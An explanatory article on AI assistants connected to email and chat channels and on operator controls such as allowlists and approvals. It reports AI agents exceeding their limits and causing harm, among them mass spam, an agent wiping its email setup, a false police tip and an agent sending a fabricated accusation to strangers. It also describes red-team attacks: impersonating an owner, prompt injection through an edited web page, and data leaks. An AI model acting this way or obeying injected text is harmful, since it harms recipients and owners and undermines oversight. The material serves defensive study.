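# AI assistants with open access to communication channels: how operators limit when they speak and act

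## How an assistant comes to be connected to every channel

An AI assistant with open access to communication channels is a program that uses a language model to read a person's or an organisation's messages and to write to other people on their behalf. Earlier chat assistants mostly stayed in their own window and replied when someone typed a question. A connected assistant works inside people's existing email accounts, text messages and group chats, and it can read and answer messages while its owner sleeps. Whoever deploys it therefore has to decide things that didn't come up with a chat window, such as whom it may write to and when it should keep quiet.

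An assistant's operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and decides what it may access and do. The operator may be an enthusiast with a spare laptop or the IT department of a large company. A channel is any route for messages, such as an email account, a text-message account, a direct message or a group chat room. (Slack, the workplace chat service, uses "channel" to mean a single chat room.) An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools, so it can take actions as well as give answers.

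Most of the controls depend on how this loop works. A language model on its own only produces text. A tool is a function that the surrounding software offers to the model, such as one that sends a given message to a given recipient. To use the tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format. The software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then writes either another request or a final answer. The software also needs a credential, which is a password, token or key that proves to a service such as WhatsApp that it may act for a particular account. The event that starts the loop is called the trigger. It can be a mention of the assistant's name, a reply to the assistant, any new message, or a timer. Because the software carries out every request, an operator can have it check each one first.

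### Two products that made it ordinary

OpenClaw is free, open-source software by the developer Peter Steinberger, who first called it Clawdbot and then, after a trademark complaint, Moltbot. It contains no model. The owner runs a program, the gateway, on a home computer or a server, and the gateway links chat apps such as WhatsApp, Signal, Telegram and iMessage to whichever model the owner picks. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* (early 2026) counted more than 116,000 stars on GitHub and described people using the software to send email, manage calendars and check in for flights. A non-profit foundation now develops it, and InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reported a major new version in September. On WhatsApp the software has no account of its own. OpenClaw's *Groups* tells new users that if the owner is in a group, OpenClaw can see that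 group and respond there.

Claude Tag is a shared assistant for a company's Slack, made by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Anthropic's launch statement, *Introducing Claude Tag* (23 June 2026), describes one Claude per channel, which everyone in the channel can see and address by typing @Claude. Administrators choose which tools and information it can use in each channel. An optional "ambient" behaviour lets it post without being asked, to flag news or follow up on quiet threads. In *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, an always-on AI teammate*, The Next Web wrote that this mode set the product apart from conventional chatbots, and expected employees and compliance teams to scrutinise software that follows workplace conversations all day. Anthropic said at launch that its internal version produced 65% of its product team's code. The product was still in public beta at the end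 of August.

### The path of one message

Suppose someone runs OpenClaw at home and belongs to a WhatsApp group of twelve relatives. A cousin addresses the assistant by name in the group, asks when Sunday's dinner starts, and asks it to tell the restaurant that two more people are coming.

The gateway holds the owner's WhatsApp credential, so it receives the cousin's message much as the owner's phone does. Chat services sometimes deliver a message twice after a dropped connection, so OpenClaw's gateway stores recent message identifiers, for 20 minutes or up to 5,000 entries, and ignores repeats. Otherwise, the cousin might get two answers and the restaurant two requests. At this point, the operator limits the assistant's access through the credential. The gateway receives nothing from accounts the operator never linked, and some services also let the operator narrow a credential with scopes,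 which are named permissions such as reading a room's history or posting messages.

Next, the gateway decides whether to run the model. It checks whether the operator permits group messages, then whether the group and sender are on the allowlist (the people or rooms the operator admits), then whether the message mentions the assistant. It drops any message that fails the allowlist check. If a message passes but does not mention the assistant, the gateway stores it as background without running the model. The rule that the assistant answers in a group only when someone addresses it by name is called mention gating. These checks are ordinary code that runs before the model receives the message, so clever phrasing does not get a sender past them.

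Once the cousin's message passes, the gateway gives the model her words with her name attached, the group messages that have piled up since the last reply, the stored history of the conversation, and the operator's standing instructions. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the allowlist by default controls who can trigger the agent but does not filter quoted or earlier text. An uncle the operator has left off the list cannot start a run, but his words can still reach the model when somebody else starts one. To prevent this, the operator has to change a separate setting, which is easy to overlook.

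The model now writes its requests, one to look at the calendar and another to message the restaurant. The software checks each request against the tools the operator allows, which can differ by room and by sender. It can also stop and ask a person for approval. The operator's instructions about tact, timing or discretion affect this stage too, but only through the model's interpretation of them. OpenClaw's developers treat such instructions as soft guidance and rely on tool rules, approvals, allowlists and sandboxing (running the agent's work in an isolated environment) for hard enforcement. They assume that someone can manipulate the model, so the operator should limit how much damage a manipulated model could do.

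The last step is delivery. By default, OpenClaw sends the model's final text straight to the group. An operator can choose a stricter mode, in which the model must call a tool to send a message to the group, and any other text it writes stays private. The model can then stay silent simply by not calling the tool.

The reply goes out from the owner's WhatsApp account. The cousin knows she is talking to the assistant because she addressed it, but the restaurant sees the owner's number and a message that the owner might have typed. OpenClaw starts its messages with a label only if the operator sets one.

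Claude Tag connects in roughly the same way but uses different accounts. According to Anthropic's *How agent identity works*, each Slack thread gets a sandbox, a temporary computer that holds no credentials for the company's systems. When Claude needs something outside the sandbox, its request goes through the Agent Proxy, which checks the destination against the administrators' rules. If a rule allows the destination, the proxy attaches the credential and forwards the request, so Claude never holds the credential. Otherwise, the proxy blocks the request. OpenClaw keeps its WhatsApp credential in a file on the owner's machine, so its developers advise owners to keep secrets out of the folders that the agent can reach.

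The name on a message also differs between channels and direct messages. In a Slack channel, Claude posts as the Claude app. According to Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds*, its ambient replies appear under the name "Claude" alone, while messages for a particular task have a bracketed description after the name. When someone asks Claude to post in another channel, a line under the post records where the request came from and on whose behalf Claude posted. In one-to-one direct messages, Claude works through the person's own connected accounts, and the work carries that person's name.

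Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* gives two reasons for not borrowing a user's account in shared channels. First, if three engineers and a product manager steer the same task, no one person's permissions are always the right ones to apply. Second, agents now act on schedules and events, often long after the person who asked has logged off. Anthropic acknowledges the drawback that a channel member without access to a code repository can ask Claude to read it if the channel has access.

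### Four powers that usually arrive together

Linking an account often lets an assistant read a channel, post in it, and start a conversation with someone new, even though linking feels like one decision. With one more setting, the assistant can often also act without a request. The defaults and limits of the two products show how separate these powers can be.

| Power | OpenClaw on a personal WhatsApp account | Claude Tag in a company's Slack |
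|---|---|---|
| Reading | Sees every group the owner is in; by default drops messages from groups off the allowlist | Reads channels it belongs to; can also find messages in other public channels by keyword |
| Posting | Writes in the owner's chats, from the owner's account | Writes as the Claude app in channels it belongs to |
| Starting a conversation | Can message anyone the account can reach | Can open a new post in another public channel of the same workspace, once it is a member |
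| Acting without a request | Runs scheduled jobs; answers every group message if the operator turns mention gating off | Replies where it judges a reply useful; runs scheduled routines |

People in a room don't notice an assistant that only reads, which is convenient for the operator but perhaps less so for the other members. OpenClaw and Claude Tag both let an assistant read more widely than it posts. OpenClaw's *Ambient room events* describes a mode in which the agent reads messages not addressed to it and updates its memory, but posts nothing to the room unless it calls the message tool. Claude Tag's keyword search covers public channels it has not joined, though an administrator can restrict the search.

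Answering a question where someone asked it is relatively low-risk, since the people present can see both the request and the answer. Starting a conversation is riskier because the recipient did not ask for the message, may not know that software wrote it, and cannot change the assistant's settings. OpenClaw's own threat model lists the ability to "send messages to anyone (if you give it WhatsApp access)", and Chris Boyd's assistant sent 500 messages early in the year. Anthropic is stricter and prevents Claude Tag from posting in channels that a company shares with another company, wherever the request comes from.

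Unlike the other capabilities, acting without a request depends on what triggers the assistant, not on the credential it holds. An assistant with every permission on an account may do nothing until someone speaks to it, and one with very few may run all night. An assistant can also act without a request and send nothing. In mid-2026, OpenClaw ran the model every thirty minutes by default to check for anything that needed attention, but it did not deliver the output until the owner named a destination. Its developers have since turned these checks into ordinary scheduled jobs.

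Claude Tag now gives Claude more initiative. Until August, a small classifier looked at each new Slack message on its own and decided whether Claude should act. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) announced that Claude itself now reads the channel's messages together and then replies, opens a thread, adds to work already under way or says nothing. In such a channel, the model decides whether to speak, without a separate classifier deciding first.

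### Why operators grant so much

There is a good case for broad access. Anthropic reports from its own use that Claude Tag's value compounds as it gains tools and context, because it can combine a Slack thread, a document, a support ticket and a database query into an answer that no single system holds. *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) gives an example from the company's product operations team. Steph Soderborg asked Claude to read all the Slack channels that covered incidents, support and product feedback, and to list every problem that enterprise customers had reported in the past week. An assistant confined to one channel could not have done this. After about 50 minutes, Claude had condensed some 120 raw findings into 23 open issues and 14 resolved ones, work that Soderborg estimated would have taken her at least a week. The first pass missed 15 issues, which turned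 up after a request to check the list, and the account comes from a vendor describing its own product.

Nearly all of that job was reading. Soderborg needed Claude to see many rooms and write in one. This is typical of vendors' examples, and it suggests that an operator can keep much of the benefit while giving the assistant much less power to post and start conversations.

Each channel an assistant can read also adds risks. In a group chat, the assistant can disturb other people. Through an email account, anyone who knows the address can put text in front of the model. Information from one channel might also surface in another, and the number of possible routes grows from six with three channels to ninety with ten. Keeping a separate memory for each channel cuts many of these routes, but the operator has to set up the separation and maintain it even when it is inconvenient. Jamieson O'Reilly,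 a security specialist quoted in Scientific American, thought the conflict between usefulness and security was built into the product: an agent of this kind is valuable because it involves "punching holes through every boundary we spent decades building."

Vendors also encourage owners to widen access, though gradually. OpenClaw's developers advise starting with the least access that works and widening it as owners gain confidence. Anthropic observes that the teams who get the most from Claude Tag grant generous access from the start, but in the same passage it recommends starting with baseline access in a few channels and adding to it deliberately, one grant at a time.

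## What happens when an assistant can send to anyone

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, began trying the AI assistant OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. He had it compile a news digest and email it to him at 5:30 every morning. It worked well until he also gave it access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service. It then sent Boyd and his wife more than 500 messages and wrote to random contacts too, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026).

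The digest only needed to go to Boyd, but iMessage let the assistant write to anyone he knew. If Boyd had been able to restrict it to his own number, it couldn't have messaged his wife or other contacts. A cap on messages per hour would also have blocked most of the messages it sent him.

Boyd blamed the software, which he called "half-baked", and wrote his own security patches for it. In the longer version of the story, The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents*, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, replied that the main security breaches come from users who don't read the guidelines, and that the project is for "tech savvy people" who understand the risks. That defence doesn't fit Boyd well, since he is a software engineer and presumably the kind of user Steinberger had in mind. The story rests on Boyd's own account, however, and the article gives no technical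 cause for the messages.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) provides a much fuller record, from a laboratory study. The team set up six OpenClaw agents in early 2026 and invited AI researchers to try to break them. Twenty took part over two weeks. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer on a rented server), an email account, and access to Discord, a group chat service. It could run any command on its machine and rewrite its own instructions, and the team put no restrictions on its tools. Four agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the other two (Doug and Mira) ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

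Every agent had an owner, who acted as its operator. Most of the eleven case studies are about what an agent did for someone who was not its owner.

In one case, a researcher asked Ash to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed, but then mentioned in a public Discord channel that the secret existed. The researcher asked it to delete the email that contained the password, but Ash had no tool for deleting email. When she kept pressing, it suggested resetting the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved, and approved again when Ash double-checked. Ash then wiped its email setup and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner, who had spent a long time getting the email to work, wrote "You broke my toy" and found the password still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

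The next day the owner asked Ash to summarise the previous day and post about it. Ash published a long account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that discussed the secret it had been asked to keep. An agent from outside the laboratory then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. The researchers call the case a disproportionate response. A rule in the software that blocked changes to the email account without the owner's approval would have prevented the worst of the harm. Ash asked for confirmation twice, but not from the owner.

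Other researchers got agents to hand over their owners' mail. One told the agent Ash that time was running out and asked for a table of all emails since the previous day, saying a list would be faster to filter. Ash returned the senders and subject lines of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher. When the researcher asked for the text, Ash supplied the contents of nine unrelated emails. Doug and Mira also ran commands, moved files and listed folders for a researcher who was not their owner. Doug refused another researcher's request to arrange a meeting with its owner, but gave away the owner's private email address in the process.

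To test whether Jarvis would disclose private information, the team gave it a fictional owner and planted a Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details in the owner's routine correspondence. Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number but disclosed it, unredacted, when the researcher then asked for the whole email. The model had apparently learned to refuse requests for sensitive information but not to check whether its replies would reveal it. An operator could have restricted the mailbox tools to the owner, but the team had deliberately left such limits off.

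### Who is giving the order

A rule that only the owner may command an agent works only if the agent can tell who the owner is. One researcher changed his Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that the user ID was different and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no history there to compare with, and it accepted him. It prepared to shut down its own system, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and reassigned administrative access. Discord's user IDs do not change when a display name does, so the operator could have prevented this by checking the ID in every channel.

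The same trick led to the study's clearest example of harmful sending, in an experiment the team ran after the two weeks ended. A researcher posing as the owner told Ash that a man named Haman Harasha was threatening the owner and all Jews. She asked Ash to warn all its email contacts and to get other agents to write about the man on Moltbook. Ash emailed its full mailing list and people outside it. It also tried to post on Moltbook, but the platform had temporarily suspended its account for unrelated reasons. Within minutes, several recipients were asking the researcher about the message, and some complained of spam.

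The name is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", the villain of the Book of Esther, so nobody's reputation was at risk. With a real person's name, the accusation would have been a serious libel, and the recipients would have received it before the owner knew. Ash did not check the accusation with anyone. Requiring approval for messages to many people at once would have stopped the message, provided the request went to the owner's verified account.

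In a slower attack that needed no impersonation, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to keep a link to it in its memory file. The researcher could edit the web page that held the document, and he later added "holidays" with special rules. On one, Ash was supposed to make other agents shut down, and on another it could send emails on request without permission. Ash followed the rules when he reminded it of the date. It sent Flux a manipulative email, removed people from the server because they were listed in a table of banned members, and passed the link to Jarvis without being asked. This is prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text it reads for an instruction from the person it works for. Ash's mistake also began to spread to another agent through ordinary messages.

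### Conversations that do not end

The looping case began with a false alarm. Ash and Flux seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut Flux down. It turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried to produce a real loop in four ways:

- They asked Ash to watch its files until nothing changed. It checked for about three minutes and stopped sensibly.
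- They asked Ash to monitor a file that changed every time it was checked. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete.
- They asked Ash to compare notes with Flux. Flux read its own earlier messages as those of a twin and posted its source code in public to compare. It sorted out the confusion after about six minutes.
- They told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages, each time with a follow-up question. The exchange went on for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write.

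Sixty thousand tokens is at most a few hundred messages' worth of text, so the expense was small. More worryingly, nothing in the setup would ever have ended the conversation. The agents even took on a project, a protocol for coordinating with one another, and Flux scheduled a job to keep checking for new messages from Ash. A limit on consecutive exchanges between agents, which is a standard control on what triggers an assistant, would have stopped the conversation early.

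Ash also had trouble stopping when people were involved. It had named six researchers in a public post without their consent, and one of them confronted it on Discord. Ash apologised and offered to remove his name. He rejected each offer as too little, and Ash kept offering more. It deleted names and research descriptions from its memory, showed him what it had removed, and finally agreed to leave the server. At one point it refused to delete its entire memory file, saying this would end it as a coherent agent. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but replied again whenever somebody new addressed it. The dispute ended when the owner told Ash that the server belonged to Ash and that it should stay.

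Shapira and colleagues point out that Ash had no way to mute incoming messages, so even a correct decision to stop talking would have failed. An operator's written instruction to stay out of an argument has the same weakness, so software outside the model has to stop passing it the messages.

Incoming messages can also use up the owner's resources. A researcher asked Doug and Mira to remember all their conversations with her, and each kept a file about her that grew with every exchange. She sent ten emails in a row with attachments of about ten megabytes, after which the email server stopped working. Neither agent had told its owner about the growing burden. A storage limit for each sender would have prevented this.

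Two of the eleven cases had little to do with unwanted sending. In one, Quinn's replies broke off with an "unknown error" when researchers asked about politically sensitive subjects, such as the imprisonment of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, apparently because the model's provider interfered. In the other, Doug taught Mira how to download research papers, and the two agents adapted the method to Mira's different machine.

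### How much the laboratory cases prove

The study was exploratory and gives no failure rates. Its participants were trying to cause trouble, they did not record every failed attempt, and the team reported the cases it found instructive. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded through a private channel. A single success shows that a weakness exists, but an operator can't use it to estimate how often an ordinary assistant will go wrong. The worst failures came from the agents on Kimi K2.5, but this is weak evidence about the two models because the team did not test both with the same attacks. Newer models may also do better.

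The agents also resisted many attempts to manipulate them. In one set of tests, an agent decoded a disguised instruction to spread a fake system notice and declined to publish it. In another test, the agent refused to send an email with a forged sender address, however the researcher framed the request. Jarvis had disclosed the bank details but would not alter them in the stored emails. Doug and Mira both dismissed a stranger who wrote claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Their reasoning was weak, though, because they confirmed their conclusion by asking the Discord account that the stranger had said was stolen. Doug later warned Mira that one researcher was making the same suspicious request of both of them, and the two agreed to be more careful.

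The agents spotted forgery and disguised commands, which are well-known forms of attack. The agents did worse with requests that sounded like office work, such as listing recent emails or sending everyone an urgent notice. An operator who tests an assistant only with obvious attacks will probably be too confident in it.

The agents also rarely acted unless a person prompted them. Ash kept asking for detailed instructions even after its owner had told it to act on its own. OpenClaw's timed checks and scheduled jobs were unreliable for part of the study, which may explain some of this, but the agents did not show more initiative after the setup was fixed. These harmful messages mostly came from agents doing what they were asked. A ban on unprompted messages would not have prevented the libel, the leaked mail or the nine-day conversation, because each began with a request.

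### Thank-you notes and a murder tip

Agents with a broad goal can bother strangers even when no attacker is involved. AI Village is a long-running public experiment in which agents from several companies use computers and email accounts to pursue goals set by its organisers. From 22 to 26 December 2025, the goal was to do random acts of kindness. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) records that the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails of appreciation to software developers and educators.

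One email went to Rob Pike, co-creator of the Go programming language, on Christmas Day. It's FOSS's *F*** You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious* attributes it to a Claude agent. Pike responded furiously in public. The developer Simon Willison, who traced the email back to the project, also found a recording of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, sending a thank-you note through Gmail to the Carpentries, a charity that teaches computing skills. Guido van Rossum, who created the Python language, and the programmer Dan Abramov complained. The agents then began writing about kindness with consent and prototyping an opt-in service.

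In a reply reported by Gizmodo, Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, accepted that Pike had had a strong negative experience but defended the value of watching how agents pursue open-ended goals. That may be valuable, but the people who received the emails had not agreed to take part. The organisers could have required approval before any email went to a new address and learned just as much from the drafts.

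The emails were friendly, and a filter that looked for insults, falsehoods or private data would have let nearly all of them through. The problem was that software sent them in bulk to strangers.

Anthropic disclosed a stranger case on 9 October 2026, in which the agent had no messaging account. The company had given its model Claude Haiku 4.5 live internet access and told it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July, one of those pages was on a Philadelphia police site and had a form for tips about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form as a possible witness and wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer.

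Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the instructions from Anthropic's report. These barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things or sending anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions". A false witness statement is arguably destructive, but the instructions left that judgment to the model. If the browser software had blocked every submission, the model would not have had to judge which ones were allowed. An operator who lists an assistant's email and chat accounts may also overlook the contact form on every website it can open.

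Nobody noticed the tip for more than two months. Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on 7 October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police then found it in their website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The police called the delay unacceptable and pointed out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

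Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of the cases it covers as minimal. That seems accurate, though the impact was small partly because of a spam filter. Anthropic also reported that a model had submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before that step. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

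The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed in its August 2026 *Incident Report* that agents in some of its cybersecurity tests had also taken unauthorized action directed at real people.

### Why a bad message is hard to contain

An operator can usually restore an earlier version of a document that an agent has damaged, but loses control of a message as soon as it arrives. Some chat services let a sender delete a message afterwards, but by then people may have read it or acted on it. Ash could destroy its own email setup but could not remove one email from the provider's mailbox. A check before sending is therefore more useful than a log of what went out, even though Anthropic needed its logs to discover the police tip.

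The recipients also don't choose to take part. Boyd chose to try an experimental assistant and could weigh its risks against the convenience of a news digest, but his contacts got only the messages. An operator tends to underestimate the burden of these messages because it falls mostly on other people, who may not complain. Pike, Abramov and van Rossum are prominent enough for their complaints to be heard, but no one knows how many other recipients were annoyed and just deleted the email.

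The harm a message does depends largely on whose name is on it. Boyd's assistant wrote from his account, so his contacts had good reason to think he was pestering them. In the laboratory, Ash had its own address, and the people who received its accusation knew that an agent had sent it and whom to ask about it, which probably limited the damage. Someone who gets the same accusation from a friend's number has less reason to doubt it, and the friend has to answer for it. The police form was worse in one respect, because the model wrote as a witness and gave the police no sign that no witness existed.

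An agent can also repeat a mistake quickly, even while its owner is asleep or in a meeting. A person who sends a foolish message usually gets a puzzled reply before sending fifty more, but Ash wrote to its whole mailing list after one instruction. A cap on the number of messages gives the owner time to notice, which would have helped Boyd a lot. It would not have stopped the police tip, which was a single message. A list of approved recipients would have stopped that tip and the thank-you notes, but not Ash's accusation, because most of the recipients were already Ash's contacts. To stop the accusation, the operator needed to know who was giving the instruction.

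## What comes in through open channels, and what leaks between them

An assistant that speaks only when asked can still cause harm because of what it reads. A stranger can steer its actions by writing to it, and it can repeat in one channel what it learned in another.

### Why a stranger's email can work as an order

A language model receives all its input as one sequence of text, including the operator's instructions, the owner's request and any email the owner wants summarised. The software can label the parts, but the model may not follow the labels. Prompt injection exploits this weakness, as it did when an edited web page misled the agent Ash.

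Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" and named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command on the site's database (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart. Nobody has found an equally reliable way to separate the two for language models, which are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language.

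An attacker has to get text to the model, which is easy through a public inbox or a group chat that includes strangers. Krebs on Security (2026) lists control over who and what can talk to an assistant among the core principles of agent security. An operator who connects a public inbox gives up much of that control.

Data can leak even when the owner makes no mistake. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant send company data to an attacker, even if the recipient never opened the email. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

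### Private data, untrusted content and a way to send

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into handing over its owner's data.

Suppose a stranger emails an assistant and asks for some of its owner's private mail. If the assistant reads only messages from its owner, the request never reaches the model. If it works from a new, empty account, it may follow the request but has no private mail to send. If it can write only to its owner, it may put the mail in a summary, but the stranger never sees that summary. Any one of these limits blocks this kind of theft, even if the model is easily fooled.

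Removing a capability completely is harder than it sounds. An owner who forwards a stranger's email to a closed assistant has exposed it to untrusted content again. The ability to send data out is even harder to remove, because a web address can carry data. Willison therefore treats a tool as able to send data if it can request a web page, load an image or even offer the user a link to click. Kolhe describes a case from July 2025 in which the researcher Johann Rehberger found a way to leak data through Anthropic's Slack connector. Slack automatically fetches links to show a preview, so an agent that posted a link could leak data without anyone clicking on it. Anthropic archived the connector instead of patching it.

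An ordinary email account has all three capabilities: it holds private mail, strangers can write to it, and it can send. Sending is often the easiest to give up. Boyd's morning digest would have worked just as well without it, whereas an email assistant that can't read its owner's mail is of little use.

An assistant with all three capabilities can leak confidential information even when its owner approves each message. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Microsoft, gives an example. Bob emails Alice a harmless-looking question with a hidden instruction, and Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply. The draft contains a confidential figure disguised as an ordinary detail. Alice reads it, sees nothing wrong and sends it. A filter that searches outgoing mail for confidential figures would probably miss the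 disguised figure too.

Willison's test covers only the theft of data. An agent with no private data can still delete files, spend money or send abuse. Operators also have to apply the test across runs if the assistant remembers things between them, because a stranger's instruction that it reads on Monday can take effect on Tuesday, when something confidential arrives.

### Customer-service chatbots that emailed other people

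*Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes attacks on companies' public chatbots. Within a few weekends, the attacks earned more than $50,000 in rewards that companies pay for reports of security flaws. De Ceukelaire, who presented the research at the hacker conference DEF CON 34, is a founding member of Intigriti, a company that runs such reward programmes.

Many chatbots offer to email customers a transcript of their conversation, and whoever is chatting controls much of what the transcript contains. One chatbot also took messages by email and trusted the sender's address, which is easy to forge. Researchers used this chatbot to send another person a phishing email, a message designed to trick its recipient. The email came from the company's own support address, so the recipient had good reason to trust it.

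That attack required no private data, so Willison's test would not have caught it. Other chatbots could look up accounts, and some answered forged requests with the customer's details and sent the attacker a copy. These chatbots had the full combination of customer records, an inbox open to anyone and the ability to reply. If the software had sent account details only to the address on file, the attacker would not have received the copy.

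Ayoub and De Ceukelaire are also sceptical of human approval. They showed that an email can look innocent to the employee who checks it while the agent reads different text, so the employee approves the agent's action based on a message the agent never read.

### How often injection succeeds

The most relevant measurements come from *LivePI*. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) connected a live OpenClaw installation to test accounts for email and three chat services, and to a real cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. They ran 169 attacks against each of five models. The attacks had five goals, including sending a summary of the inbox to an outsider, switching off the firewall and transferring money.

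All 15 group-chat attacks succeeded against every model, while 2% to 20% of the 50 email attacks succeeded, depending on the model. In the group attacks, a member whom the owner had never approved mentioned the assistant and asked directly for the harmful action, while the emails used ten kinds of deception.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference at least partly to how OpenClaw passed messages to the model. It gave a group member's message the same label as a request from the user, but labelled an email as the output of a tool. The models therefore had more reason to distrust the email than the group member's message. A better model might not help much, because the software had already presented a stranger's message as a user's request. The operator has to tell the software which members may give orders.

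The researchers also tested a defence that screened incoming text and checked each tool call against fixed rules before it ran. They tested it only on GPT-5.3-Codex, and no attack succeeded. The defence interrupted only nine of 899 tool calls on a separate set of ordinary tasks. However, they had written the rules with these attacks in mind, so an attacker with a different goal might do better.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reported higher success rates in a set of tests that included legal work. Injected text succeeded in 65% of cases against GPT-5.2 running in OpenClaw, but in only 12.5% against Claude Opus 4.6 in the same software. One type of attack, which redirected confidential emails to unauthorised recipients, worked against GPT-5.2 in 88% of cases. An operator's choice of model clearly matters, but even the most resistant model was sometimes vulnerable.

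Success rates were much lower in a public competition. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent also concealed what it had done. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. These rates include every failed attempt, so they aren't comparable with tests that use a fixed set of attacks.

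Even a 0.5% success rate is not very reassuring for a public inbox, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who sent 200 emails would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and a good mail filter would stop some of them, but the calculation still shows why Willison criticizes products that promise to catch 95% of attacks.

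More recent models have the problem too. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them with 30 simulated services. Harmless requests led to harm, including leaks, in 7.6% to 31.6% of the scenarios, which were designed to expose such failures.

### Repeating one room's contents in another

An assistant can also leak information without any attacker. Kolhe gives an example from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body. A chief financial officer (CFO) connects an assistant to a Slack channel using her own credentials. A junior analyst asks it about the quarter's pay budget. The assistant opens the salary files, because the CFO is allowed to read them, and posts an answer that reveals the chief executive's pay to everyone in the channel. The software checked whether the CFO was allowed to read the files but not whether the people in the channel were.

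AI assistants have leaked private data in real companies. Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack* reports that a month of testing two workplace assistants turned up leaks of other employees' Gmail and Zoom data in threads with several participants. In the laboratory study by Shapira and colleagues, an agent gave its owner's mail to a researcher who had simply asked for it.

*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models make this mistake in 562 generated workplace group chats. Each chat ended with a question to an assistant that spoke for one member of a team of 20. The assistant's notes mixed private facts about that person with practical constraints. A good answer would use the constraints without revealing the private facts, for example by declining extra shifts for someone without mentioning their chronic illness.

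In one comparison, the researchers gave each model the same material and told it who should not learn the private information. They varied only whether one colleague or the whole group would read the answer. GPT-5.5 leaked in 14% of the one-to-one cases and 27% of the group cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 10% and 23%. Five smaller models leaked in 57% to 70% of the group cases, and only one of them leaked slightly less often to a group than to a single reader. Some people run a small model at home to keep their data off a company's servers, but such a model is more likely than a larger one to reveal that data to their colleagues.

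Without a warning about who should not see the information, GPT-5.5 leaked it in 49% of cases. A moderately strict privacy instruction reduced this to 25% and barely affected the usefulness of its answers. The strictest instruction reduced leaks to 9%, but the share of useful answers fell from 82% to 66%. Operators should therefore include a privacy instruction but not rely on it to prevent leaks.

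These figures may overstate the harm, since Ruzzetti and colleagues counted any disclosure as a leak, even if some coworkers already knew the information. The conversations were also synthetic. Still, in many of the leaks by the strongest models, the model could identify, when asked separately, who was in the conversation and whether the information was suitable for the group, but it disclosed the information anyway.

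### Using only what every reader may see

Bhatt and colleagues propose that ordinary code make the decision instead of the model. Before the model reads anything, the code should check the permissions of everyone who will see the answer. Kolhe calls this audience-aware authorisation.

Suppose Ana runs a small software company, Ben is one of her engineers, and Chloe is a freelance tester. They share a chat room with an assistant that can open four documents.

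| Document | Ana may read | Ben may read | Chloe may read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary list | Yes | No | No |
| Project budget | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chloe's contract | Yes | No | Yes |
| Test schedule | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ana asks in the room whether the company can afford two more weeks of testing. If the assistant used Ana's permissions, it could read all four documents, and its answer might tell Ben what Chloe charges or tell Chloe what Ben earns. The safe answer uses only the documents that all three may read, which is the intersection of their permissions:

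R(Ana) ∩ R(Ben) ∩ R(Chloe) = {test schedule}

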